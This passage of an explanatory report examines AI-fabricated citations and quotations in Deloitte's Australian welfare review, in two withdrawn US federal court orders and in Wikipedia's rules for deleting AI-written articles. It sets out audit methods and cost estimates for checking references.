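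On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review put the concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, whose *Documents Released Under FOI* includes the exchange. Crawford had confirmed that neither this book nor another attributed to her existed, though she had published a book with a similar title in 2017. The footnotes also cited an apparently invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney.

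Five days later the journalist asked about a court judgment. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" on the burden of proof in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, the government's earlier scheme for automatically raising debts against welfare recipients. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the quotation nor the two paragraphs that Deloitte cited. The case number in the footnotes belongs to an unrelated migration case.

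### How Deloitte and the department responded

Deloitte at first understated the problem. In a press statement drafted on 22 August, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it assured the department in writing that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list, and did not mention AI.

On 2 September Deloitte gave a fuller account in a letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees the government's panel of consultancies (Department of Finance, *FOI 25-26/084*). Deloitte wrote that the employment department had consented to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Beyond this agreed use, it said, its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations.

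Deloitte added that it had told the employment department why the errors occurred. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never attributed them to AI. Her letter, in the department's other *Documents released under FOI*, also refers to Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

Deloitte's account doesn't fully explain where the invented book came from. Its staff had given the AI tool a complete list of sources along with the draft citations. Either the book was missing from that list, in which case anyone who compared the finished footnotes with it would have seen the addition, or the book was already there and must have got in earlier. Two web addresses in the footnotes also end with a site's name followed by "+2" or "+10". These look like the labels a chatbot attaches to search results,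 which suggests somebody pasted in references from a chatbot's answer.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of $97,587.11, arguing that this payment was for a report of professional quality, and Deloitte did. The refund was about 22% of the price, and its size reflects the payment schedule more than the harm done. Some later articles give the wrong amount. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* gives $290,000, which is the contract's full price in US dollars, and Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* gives A$440,000, the same price in Australian dollars.

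*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the responsible partner was leaving the firm, and that the employment department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. The Department of Finance had asked other agencies about Deloitte's work for them and was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. A breach could have led to further repayments. No outcome seems to be public.

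### What the corrected version changed

The department replaced the report on its website on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article, counts more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes and describes a rewritten reference list. Deloitte had also revised the account of the Amato case in the body of the report, so its assurance that only footnotes contained errors was wrong.

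The web page that carries the report, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte had sent the department a copy with every change marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution".

The corrected version also disclosed the use of AI, though perhaps not all of it. In its covering letter to the department, Deloitte said that the methodology sections now recorded the agreed tool for analysing code, but it did not mention disclosing the use of AI in the two tasks that had caused the errors.

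The department published a third version of the report on 3 February 2026, although the report had already been corrected and reissued once and Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a review of the whole document. The department's page attributes the third version to "identified corrections" but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear whether they concern references.

### Who could have caught the errors

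Three sets of people had the report before the public did. The released documents show something of what each of them checked.

| Who | What they checked | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's project team | AI output, with some errors corrected | A comparison of every citation with its source |
| The responsible partner and the firm's reviewers | Unknown | Any public account of what they read |
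| The department | Broken links and page numbers | A search for sources without links |

Deloitte has given two accounts of its checks. In September it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In Deloitte (2025), a letter of apology dated 14 October, its chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if the team did some checking but skipped a required stage. A firm needs to enforce its rules if staff skipped a review, but needs a better review if they carried it out and still missed errors.

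The department's check is the best documented. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte twelve formatting points, nine of them about broken links. Someone had evidently clicked the links in the footnotes, but the invented books and articles had no links, so this check could not expose them.

### Whether the findings still stood

Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors do not affect its findings, and Fortune (2025) quotes the corrected report to that effect. The department also stood by the findings, although Rishniw had warned that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis. Rudge, however, argued that nobody could trust the recommendations. The Greens accused Deloitte of "wilful negligence" but, in the same press release, cited its findings as a reason to end payment suspensions.

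A false reference removes the support it was supposed to give a finding, but it doesn't make the finding wrong. The review drew on academic literature, programme documents, interviews with staff and comparisons with other agencies, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*. The main finding, that Deloitte could not assure the system's lawfulness, seems to depend mostly on the code and the documents, so it may well still be valid. However, AI also helped to analyse the code, and checking the references does not test that analysis.

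The recommendations are easier to challenge. Deloitte cited Carney's article to support rebuilding the system from flexible modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modules would make it easier to treat people individually. That may be true, but the recommendation then depends on Deloitte's own reasoning, and the citation adds little support.

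Within hours of the first questions, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with a single chapter she had co-written, but gave no page numbers. It proposed replacing the invented Adams article with a real one about the office of the information commissioner. Such quick substitutions suggest that the argument had never depended on these sources. This supports Deloitte's claim that the findings were unaffected, but it also means that the footnotes made the report seem to draw on more scholarship than it did.

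### A citation audit

An auditor can test each reference in three steps:

1. **Find the source.** She looks for it in a library catalogue, on the journal's contents page or in a court's database, and compares the author, title, date and number. The number alone is not enough, as the migration case shows. A web search for the title can also mislead her, because other documents may have copied the false reference.
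2. **Read the cited passage.** She opens the source at the page given and checks that it supports the sentence in the report. If the report quotes it, she searches for the exact words.
3. **Reread the argument without the reference.** If other sources that she has checked support the claim, the author can delete the faulty reference. If nothing else does, the author has to withdraw or weaken the claim, along with any recommendation that follows from it.

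The author shouldn't just look for a new source that fits the old sentence, because they will usually find something without having checked whether the claim is true.

After the journalist asked questions, the department checked the report's 141 footnotes line by line. In a spreadsheet of the footnotes, officials marked roughly a third of the entries "review required". They could not find the source for about 20. Many of the other problems were minor, such as a missing co-author. The spreadsheet has no column for whether a source supports the claim, so the check covered only whether the sources existed and were cited correctly.

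Even that check was inconsistent. Officials noticed that Deloitte had given the wrong number for a 2017 ombudsman's report in three footnotes, but marked two others with the same mistake as "accurate". An auditor can avoid this by sorting references by source and checking each source's details once.

The department did not record how long the work took, and there seems to be no published measurement for a report of this kind. The following estimate for 140 references therefore uses assumed times:

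| Step | References | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source | 140 | 3 | 7 |
| Read the cited passage | 120 | 10 | 20 |
| Reread the argument without the reference | 45 | 5 | 4 |

The second row leaves out the 20 sources nobody could find, and the third is based on the assumption that one in three references has some fault. The total is 31 hours, or about four working days. At $300 an hour, the audit would cost roughly 2% of what the department paid for the report. Long books, sources behind paywalls and foreign-language material would add to the time.

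The department had given itself until the end of 2 July to send comments, a day and a half after its email about links. One official could have finished the first step in that time, and a spot check would have been faster. If 20 of 140 references are untraceable, a random sample of 20 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them. Looking up the sample takes about an hour, and finding one untraceable reference would have justified the full audit.

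### Contract terms on AI use and refunds

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had issued model AI clauses by the time Deloitte delivered the report, but agencies did not have to use them (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025, *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*). Deloitte's contract also predated the clauses.

The Department of Finance has since added AI clauses to its templates for consultancy work. If a client consents to AI, the terms in the department's *FOI 25-26/174* allow the supplier to use only systems the client has approved, and require it to check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes plans to make suppliers on two government panels declare any AI they intend to use when they quote for work. Contractors would also remain fully responsible for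 work done with AI. In the United States, Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) describes a draft clause with a similar duty to disclose.

A duty to declare AI use would have covered its use for citations, and detailed records might have shown how the invented book got into the footnotes. The duty to check output adds less, because Deloitte had already trained its team to compare AI output with the sources. A client could instead require a citation log with the report, listing who opened each source and which passage supports the claim, and then check a sample of the entries.

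The department had a clear claim to the final instalment because it had linked that payment to quality. A client that wants more protection could hold back a larger share of the fee until it has finished its own audit. Deloitte does not appear to have published any changes to its review rules.

### Similar cases since

Deloitte faced the same problem in Canada in November 2025, over a 526-page health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Tender documents there now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI. Consultancies and public bodies have since had to correct or withdraw several other documents:

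| Document | Reported faults in citations | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's Canadian health plan | At least 4 nonexistent | Corrected and reissued |
| EY Canada's study of loyalty schemes | 16 of 27 nonexistent | Withdrawn in May 2026 |
| KPMG's report on AI agents | 40 of 45 misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to check | Withdrawn by June 2026 |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 nonexistent | Withdrawn in April 2026 |

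The EY and KPMG counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software and benefits from such stories. But others can check whether a source exists, and both firms removed their reports. Neither report appears to have been paid client work, so there was no fee to refund.

The KPMG case also involved false claims about named organisations. UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed the study's descriptions of how they used AI, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. Checking that the sources exist would not have caught all of these claims. An author who describes a company's practice can ask the company to confirm the description before publication.

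iAfrica also mentions a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. At that rate, a spot check of 20 footnotes would have had only about a two-in-three chance of including one.

In most of these cases, outsiders such as academics, journalists or GPTZero exposed the errors, which they could do only because the documents were public. Outsiders don't see internal reports, so if the analyst's purchasing report cited an invented market study, the committee would probably never learn of it unless the firm had somebody look the study up.

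## Two withdrawn orders in United States federal courts

Court rulings get more outside scrutiny than most office documents because the losing side's lawyers look for mistakes in them. On 23 July 2025, two federal judges in unrelated cases, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers found false statements in them. Both judges later confirmed that a member of staff had used AI, and both removed the faulty text from the docket, the official public record of what the court and the parties have filed.

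The judges gave the fullest accounts in letters of October 2025, answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Their explanations are much the same, and both leave out some important details.

### How early drafts reached the docket

In the New Jersey case, shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, accuse it of misleading investors about its chances of getting a product approved. CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit, and he issued an opinion on 30 June. According to Neals (2025), a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission or telling anyone. Neals did not allow generative AI for research or drafting, but he had told his staff this only verbally.

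CorMedix's lawyers sent the court a list of errors on 22 July, and Grassley (2025) repeats the main ones in his letter to Neals. Two quotations attributed to the company and its chief executive did not appear in the cited sources, and other quotations did not appear in the cited judgments. The opinion also said that courts had refused to dismiss earlier lawsuits when they had dismissed them. Those mistakes were serious because Neals was also deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit, and each misreported case would have seemed to favour the shareholders.

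In Mississippi, teachers, students and parents challenged a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Judge Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks enforcement of a law for a few weeks until the court can hold a full hearing. Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk, who helps a judge with research and drafting, had used the AI search tool Perplexity to summarise public documents from the docket.

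Corder (2025) reported in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* that both sides noticed the errors. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, quoted words that the law does not contain, and relied on written testimony from four people whose statements appear nowhere in the record. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and filed a motion to correct it.

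Both judges say that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a check with citation software, but that in each case an early draft went onto the docket before that review. This is plausible, but neither says who filed the draft or whether the judge himself had read it. Langham (2025), in *Just Delete It?*, a blog post about the two cases, asks how an intern or a clerk could release a decision without the judge's agreement. Either the chambers (the judge's office) had no effective way to stop staff from filing a ruling without approval, or the judge approved the draft and was among those who missed the errors.

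### What replaced the faulty rulings

The day after the lawyers' letter, Neals responded with a short text order in which he wrote that the opinion had been "entered in error" and told the clerk of court to remove it. By then the opinion had been public for just over three weeks. Its docket entries remain but now only refer readers to a text order.

He issued a new 60-page opinion on 19 August, dated that day, and refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In an easily overlooked footnote on page ten, he disclosed that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, but he mentioned neither the errors nor AI (Neals, 2025, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*). Grassley complained, incorrectly, that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn version.

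Wingate replaced the first order with a corrected one on 23 July. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, the replacement had a filing stamp of 20 July but a signature dated 22 July. Wingate points out that his staff updated the docket entry to show the replacement. However, the new order was not labelled "corrected" and did not mention the old one, which Grassley (2025) objects to in his letter to Wingate. Anyone who downloaded only the document could reasonably have taken it for the order of 20 July.

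The correction was also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) noted that the replacement still cited a 1974 appeal judgment, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not seem to exist. Wingate attributes the errors in the original order to a skipped review. Either his staff skipped the review again in the hurry to correct the order, or the review failed to catch the citation.

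### The request to restore the original

On 28 July the attorney general's office asked Wingate to put both versions on the docket and explain the errors. It argued that news reports had already quoted the faulty passages, and that erasing the order made the confusion harder to clear up. The state also expected the case to go to the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeal court. *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) quotes its argument that the parties were entitled to a complete record for that appeal.

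Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the mistakes clerical and relied on a procedural rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He also noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. In his October letter, he explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm facts, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning or the result.

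That distinction is hard to accept for some of the errors. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (2025), a later ruling in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, Wingate lists four things a judge must weigh before granting a restraining order, including whether the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The withdrawn order described specific effects on three state universities that the plaintiffs had never alleged, and testimony that nobody had given. Both could count as evidence of harm and so help justify the order, unlike a clerical mistake such as a wrong date.

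The decision itself may still have been sound. On 18 August, after a two-day hearing at which three witnesses testified, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction. In that ruling he acknowledged that he had revised and corrected the July order, and he gave the true date of the correction, 23 July. *Mississippi appeals injunction over enforcement of anti-DEI law to Fifth Circuit* (Pittari, 2025) reported in September that the state had appealed against the injunction, so the missing July order matters less than it would have in an appeal against that order.

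Both originals remained accessible on the public docket because CorMedix's lawyers had attached the June opinion to their letter and the attorney general's office had attached the first restraining order to its second motion. To find either one, a reader has to know which exhibit to open. In his letter, Wingate directs the Senate to the exhibit in his case but twice gives the case number as 21-cv-417 instead of 25-cv-417. The clerks' offices also keep copies under the courts' rules on record retention, but these are not on the public docket.

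### Taking an order down or leaving it up

Both judges said they removed the faulty text so that no one would cite it in a later case, and they were particularly concerned about people who represent themselves. This reason is stronger for a court ruling than for a consultancy report, because lawyers cite earlier rulings as authority. A judge who relied on the June opinion could have repeated its false account of other courts' decisions. The Mississippi order also restricted what state officials could do, so the version that named the wrong defendants left doubt about who had to obey it.

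Removal only partly prevents this, because news sites had already quoted the Mississippi order or linked to it, and the court cannot recall those copies. A lawyer who finds one and looks up the docket will learn that the judge replaced the order, but she needs both versions to work out which passages were false.

Access to the original also lets the public judge the court's explanation. In July Neals described his opinion as "entered in error", and on 1 August Wingate called the mistakes in his order clerical. Readers could see that these errors included invented quotations and nonexistent testimony only because they could still obtain the rulings. The Mississippi order was also in force for three days before its replacement, and anyone it affected then has an interest in knowing exactly what it said.

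A marked withdrawal addresses both concerns. The court leaves the original order under its old docket number but prints a notice across every page, with the date of withdrawal, the number of the replacement and a warning not to cite the original. Lawyers can then see from any page that they can't rely on the order, and the public can still read it. The replacement gets its own number and its real date, and its first page lists what the judge changed. If the judge wants the ban on enforcement to run continuously from the original date, he can write that into the new order instead of changing its date.

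The two courts did some of this:

| | New Jersey opinion | Mississippi order | Marked withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in its old place | Removed | Removed | Kept, with a notice on every page |
| Docket entry | Refers to a text order | Notes the replacement | Links both versions |
| Date on the replacement | True date | Stamped 20 July, signed 22 July, filed 23 July | True date |
| Notice in the replacement | Footnote on page ten | None | First page, with a list of changes |
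| Explanation of AI use | October, at a senator's request | October, at a senator's request | At the time of withdrawal |

Neals came closer than Wingate to a marked withdrawal. He could have marked it fully by leaving the June opinion in place with a notice and moving his footnote to the first page.

Neither judge gave confidentiality as a reason for removing the rulings, although a court may have to block access to a ruling that reveals confidential information. Both said that the staff members had not used confidential case information, so there was none to protect.

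Wingate wrote that no applicable policy required him to label a corrected opinion. Without such a policy, the state had little to cite when it asked for the original to be restored, and its request went to the judge who had removed it. Wikipedia editors, by comparison, can ask others to reconsider a deletion.

### New procedures in the two chambers

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. This is an effective check for invented cases, because they are not in the database to print. It also makes the next step of a citation audit easier, since the judge already has the cited page.

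The printouts would not have exposed most of the errors in the July order. To catch those, a reviewer has to compare the names with the list of parties, the quotations with the text of the law, and the testimony with the record. The second clerk may do this, but Wingate doesn't describe what she has to check. Langham objects more generally that a judge cannot meet his responsibility by having one clerk check another's work. A second reader can still be useful if the judge also reads the draft.

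Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and says he strengthened his review process, without giving details. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but the intern had already broken one rule in chambers and another at law school, and Neals learned of the errors from the lawyers. Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI, including his citation-checking software, because his staff cannot avoid them. This makes it difficult to distinguish banned tools from permitted ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought chambers had more to gain from using the technology.

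Both judges blamed an early draft going onto the docket before review, and neither set of changes clearly prevents that from happening again. A better review doesn't help if a draft can be docketed without it. The filing system would have to block any ruling until the judge had approved that exact version for filing. Either judge's chambers may have introduced such a control, but neither letter describes one.

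### The judiciary's interim guidance on AI

The federal courts' central administration sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and court staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. A task force set up earlier that year had written it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes its contents as general suggestions, meant to allow experiments with AI while permanent policy is in preparation. The main ones are:

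- Judges should avoid delegating core functions, such as deciding a case, to AI.
- Anyone who uses AI on a new legal question should take extreme care.
- Users should review and independently verify everything an AI tool produces.
- Users, and those who approve the use of AI, remain accountable for the work.
- Courts should consider defining which tasks staff may use approved tools for.

Staff in both chambers would probably have caught most of the errors if they had followed the third suggestion. But it is a recommendation, and both chambers already had review procedures that somebody bypassed. The Administrative Office's summary doesn't mention how to withdraw a faulty ruling.

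The guidance asks users only to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The Mississippi case shows the problem with leaving this to users. In July Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Vance and Bose that the errors looked like AI's but that perhaps nobody could prove it. Three months passed before Wingate himself said whether AI had been used. With a provenance record of each draft, he could have said so on the day the question arose.

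Grassley praised the judges' honesty but called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. He later repeated the demand on the Senate floor, according to the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

### Lawyers who file false citations

Lawyers face stricter consequences for the same mistakes. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing that law. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks this rule, or report her to the state licensing body. Grassley's letters mention a $5,000 penalty over a motion that cited eight nonexistent cases. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over citations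 that AI had invented.

On 3 September, about a month after Wingate had refused to explain his order, a magistrate judge handling part of another of his cases required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent citations had got into a brief and what he was doing to prevent more errors. Wingate gave similar information in October, but in an unsworn letter and only after a senator had asked.

Two reasons for treating judges differently are that they need independence from the people whose cases they decide and that a higher court can overturn their rulings. But an appeal corrects the result of a case and may never establish how a false quotation got into the ruling. Vance and Bose point out that it is also harder to demand an explanation from a federal judge, who has a lifetime appointment, than from a lawyer.

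It is unclear how often lawyers or judges rely on invented authorities. The Administrative Office does not systematically track such incidents nationally, and it collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases. Damien Charlotin, who alerted The Volokh Conspiracy to the Mississippi order, keeps a public list called the AI Hallucination Cases Database. The list can include only errors that someone noticed, so it gives a minimum number of cases and no error rate.

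## How Wikipedia deletes AI-written articles

Anyone who objects to a deletion on Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write, can ask the person who deleted the article to restore it. Unlike the state in the Mississippi case, they can then take the matter to a page where other volunteers decide.

The public can see much more of how people decide what to remove on Wikipedia than in the Amazon and Deloitte cases. Wikipedia's deletion rules are public, as are the debates that led to them, the reasons for deletions and the appeals. Amazon's reported approval rule became known through leaks, and the letters about Deloitte's report through freedom-of-information law.

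Deletion is also easier on Wikipedia than in an office. Nobody requested most of the articles, and readers can usually manage without one on a minor botanist, whereas a purchasing committee needs its quarterly report. The procedures described here apply to the English-language Wikipedia.

### The volunteers who look for AI text

Wikipedia calls its contributors editors, and almost anyone can be one. A small group of editors, the administrators, can also delete pages and block accounts. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, a news round-up by Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), reports that there were 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low. The number first fell below 500 in 2019.

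Wikipedia editors began debating chatbot text in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In spring 2023, an inquiry into one editor's suspected hoaxes grew into a wider search for AI-generated articles. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and repair such text, lists both discussions on its page. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the group started after a few editors noticed unnatural writing with clear signs of AI.

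The group has no formal authority over other editors. It publishes advice, including a long list of signs of AI writing, and runs a noticeboard. An editor who suspects someone of adding AI text can start a discussion there, and others can examine that person's contributions. The discussion stays public, so editors can later cite it as grounds for removing text.

Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns that these are only potential signs of a problem. Too much bold type, for example, is easy to fix, but it may point to claims that the cited sources don't support. An editor who only tidies the formatting makes the text harder to detect as AI-written and leaves any unsupported claims in place.

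### Five rules in a year

In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete certain unreviewed AI pages without discussion, a procedure called speedy deletion. During the debate, a volunteer who reviews new articles complained that he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

In November, Wikipedia followed with a guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch, which was only a few lines long at the time. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* shows that the two rules left a gap, because editors were not to start articles with AI but could still add AI text to existing ones if they reviewed it properly.

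Editors closed that gap on 20 March 2026 by banning the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, many of whom had seen the November guideline as a placeholder. The ban has two exceptions, which Bluerasberry and colleagues reproduce:

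- An editor may ask an AI model for basic corrections to her own writing and accept some of them after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- She may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if she follows separate guidance on translation.

These exceptions are sensible but hard to enforce, because a finished paragraph doesn't show whether a model wrote it or only corrected a person's sentences. Finished code similarly doesn't show whether an engineer used AI.

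By June 2026 Wikipedia also had a guideline on presumptive removal, which lets editors remove a person's contributions because of their record of AI use, without proving that each one is faulty. Then in August editors widened speedy deletion to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (LLM stands for large language model).

### Speedy deletion

Editors normally discuss a contested deletion for about a week. Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion allow a shortcut for pages that have "no practical chance of surviving discussion":

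1. Any editor who finds such a page adds a template, a ready-made notice, requesting deletion.
2. An administrator compares the page with the criterion for AI-generated pages.
3. If the page meets the criterion, the administrator can delete it at once. Otherwise the page stays, and editors can still correct it, mark it with a warning or propose it for an ordinary deletion.
4. The author or anyone else can ask the administrator to restore the page, or appeal to other editors.

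Under the August 2025 rule, three obvious signs counted as evidence of AI writing. The first was text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about the model's last training update. The other two were references that don't exist and references unrelated to the subject.

These signs suggest both that a model wrote the page and that nobody read it carefully before publishing, since a careful reader would have deleted the chatbot's greeting. Long dashes, curly quotation marks and words like "moreover" are much weaker evidence because plenty of people use them. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that such features alone are not enough to establish that AI wrote a page.

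Signs of AI writing in an article's references need careful checking, because a broken link may point to a page that has moved, and a book missing from one library's catalogue may be in another's. An administrator should search for a source that appears to be invented before deleting an article over it, as in the first step of a citation audit.

An author can also avoid speedy deletion by removing the greeting and checking that the references exist, even if the article still attributes false claims to real sources. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" in August 2025 because pages without the obvious signs would still go through a week of discussion.

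The August 2026 change addresses part of this problem. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the change added technical indicators of AI output. The earlier rule covered pages that only a model could plausibly have written and that nobody seemed to have reviewed. The new wording emphasises whether AI wrote the page. This is consistent with the March ban, under which human review no longer makes AI-written text acceptable. The editor who closed the discussion noted that it had left some doubt about how to treat program code and templates.

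### Presumptive removal

Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* applies to people who have used AI in many contributions. It sets conditions for both the contributor and the text. Wikipedia already had a similar rule for people who had repeatedly copied text from elsewhere.

The conditions for the contributor concern blocks and inactivity. A block from only part of the site also counts. A block still in force must have lasted long enough for the person to appeal, usually about a week, and must not be under appeal or discussion. Someone counts as inactive if they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.

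The text has to match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have found to be very likely AI-generated. Editors therefore have to work out when the person started using AI. Text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is very unlikely to qualify.

If the person added text to an article that others also wrote, any editor can revert the additions without reviewing them. If that person is the article's only significant author, removal takes longer:

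1. An editor puts a notice on the article proposing deletion, with a link to the discussion that justifies it.
2. The notice stays up for five days, during which any editor can object. An objector is expected to review the text and its sources first.
3. If the notice is still there after five days, an administrator who has had no part in the case checks that it meets the guideline's conditions.
4. If it does, the administrator deletes the article.

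Whoever removes text should link to the guideline and the discussion, and invite others to restore the text if they're willing to take responsibility for it. An editor who restores it has to review all the content closely, which may include checking that the sources are reliable and support the claims, and rewriting passages whose tone is wrong. If the article has already been deleted, an editor can ask for it back as long as they do this work soon afterwards. An editor who keeps restoring text that breaks the rules risks sanctions.

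The two procedures compare as follows:

| | Speedy deletion | Presumptive removal |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Obvious signs in the page itself | The author's record and a match in timing and pattern |
| Who can start it | Any editor | Any editor |
| Who removes the text | An administrator | Any editor for additions; an uninvolved administrator for whole articles |
| Waiting period | None | None for additions; five days for whole articles |
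| How to get the text back | Ask the administrator or appeal | Review the text and its sources, and take responsibility for them |

### One article from publication to restoration

In this invented example, an account that has made a few small corrections a month since 2019 publishes 60 biographies of minor scientists in May 2026. One, published on 14 May, describes a Danish botanist and cites twelve references, all of which exist. It contains no remarks addressed to a chatbot's user, so it doesn't qualify for speedy deletion.

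On 3 June an editor reading another of the 60 articles finds a claim that isn't in the cited book. She reports the account on the AI noticeboard. Volunteers check ten of the articles against their sources and find unsupported claims in eight. All ten have the same headings, and several contain citation codes that a chatbot left. An administrator blocks the account on 8 June.

The account's owner doesn't appeal. On 17 June an editor compares the botanist's biography with the ten that the volunteers examined. It dates from the same month and has the same headings, so she puts the notice on it. She leaves the small corrections from 2019 alone because they don't fit the timing or the pattern.

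After five days without an objection, an uninvolved administrator confirms that the block is old enough, nobody is appealing it, the discussion supports the removal, and nobody else wrote a significant part of the article. He deletes the article on 22 June. By then nobody has compared it with its twelve sources, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to.

In September a historian of botany notices the article is missing and asks for it back. She opens all twelve sources, corrects three dates, cuts two paragraphs she can't support, and restores the rest. She is then responsible for any mistakes that remain.

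### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary deletion discussion, the person who wants an article removed has to find something wrong with it. Under presumptive removal, they only have to show that the author has a history of AI use and that the article fits that pattern. Anyone who wants to keep the article then has to show that its content is sound.

Editors find quick deletion attractive because AI has made articles so easy to produce. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem unless there is an equally quick way to delete it. This argument applies more strongly to presumptive removal, because the articles it covers take longer to check.

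The times assumed for the citation audit of Deloitte's report, three minutes to find a source and ten to read the cited passage, give a rough idea of the difference. An article with twelve references then takes 156 minutes to check, or 2.6 hours. If the account's owner spent ten minutes on each article, the totals are:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Produce 60 articles with AI | 10 |
| Check every reference in all 60 | 156 |
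| Check ten articles, then remove the other 50 at five minutes each | 30 |

Even the short method takes the volunteers three times as long as the articles took to produce. Checking everything would take nearly 16 times as long, so one person producing articles could keep several volunteers busy indefinitely.

Removing unchecked articles is reasonable only if most of them are bad enough. Suppose that *p* is the share of faulty articles, *c* is the time needed to check one, and *v* is the time a person would need to write a sound replacement. Removing an article unread saves *c* hours but wastes an average of (1 − *p*) × *v* hours of sound work. Removal therefore makes sense when

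(1 − *p*) × *v* < *c*.

If a replacement takes four hours to write and eight in ten articles are faulty, deleting an article without checking it loses an average of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for checking it. Checking would save time only if fewer than 35% of the articles were faulty. The sample is small, but eight faulty articles out of ten still suggests a true rate of at least about 45%.

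This calculation leaves out the effect on the author. It also assumes that the volunteers chose the ten articles at random, which the guideline doesn't require. If they began with the ones that looked worst, the other 50 may be much better. The guideline does require the text to match in timing and pattern, which helps to exclude unrelated work but doesn't measure how much of the matching work is faulty.

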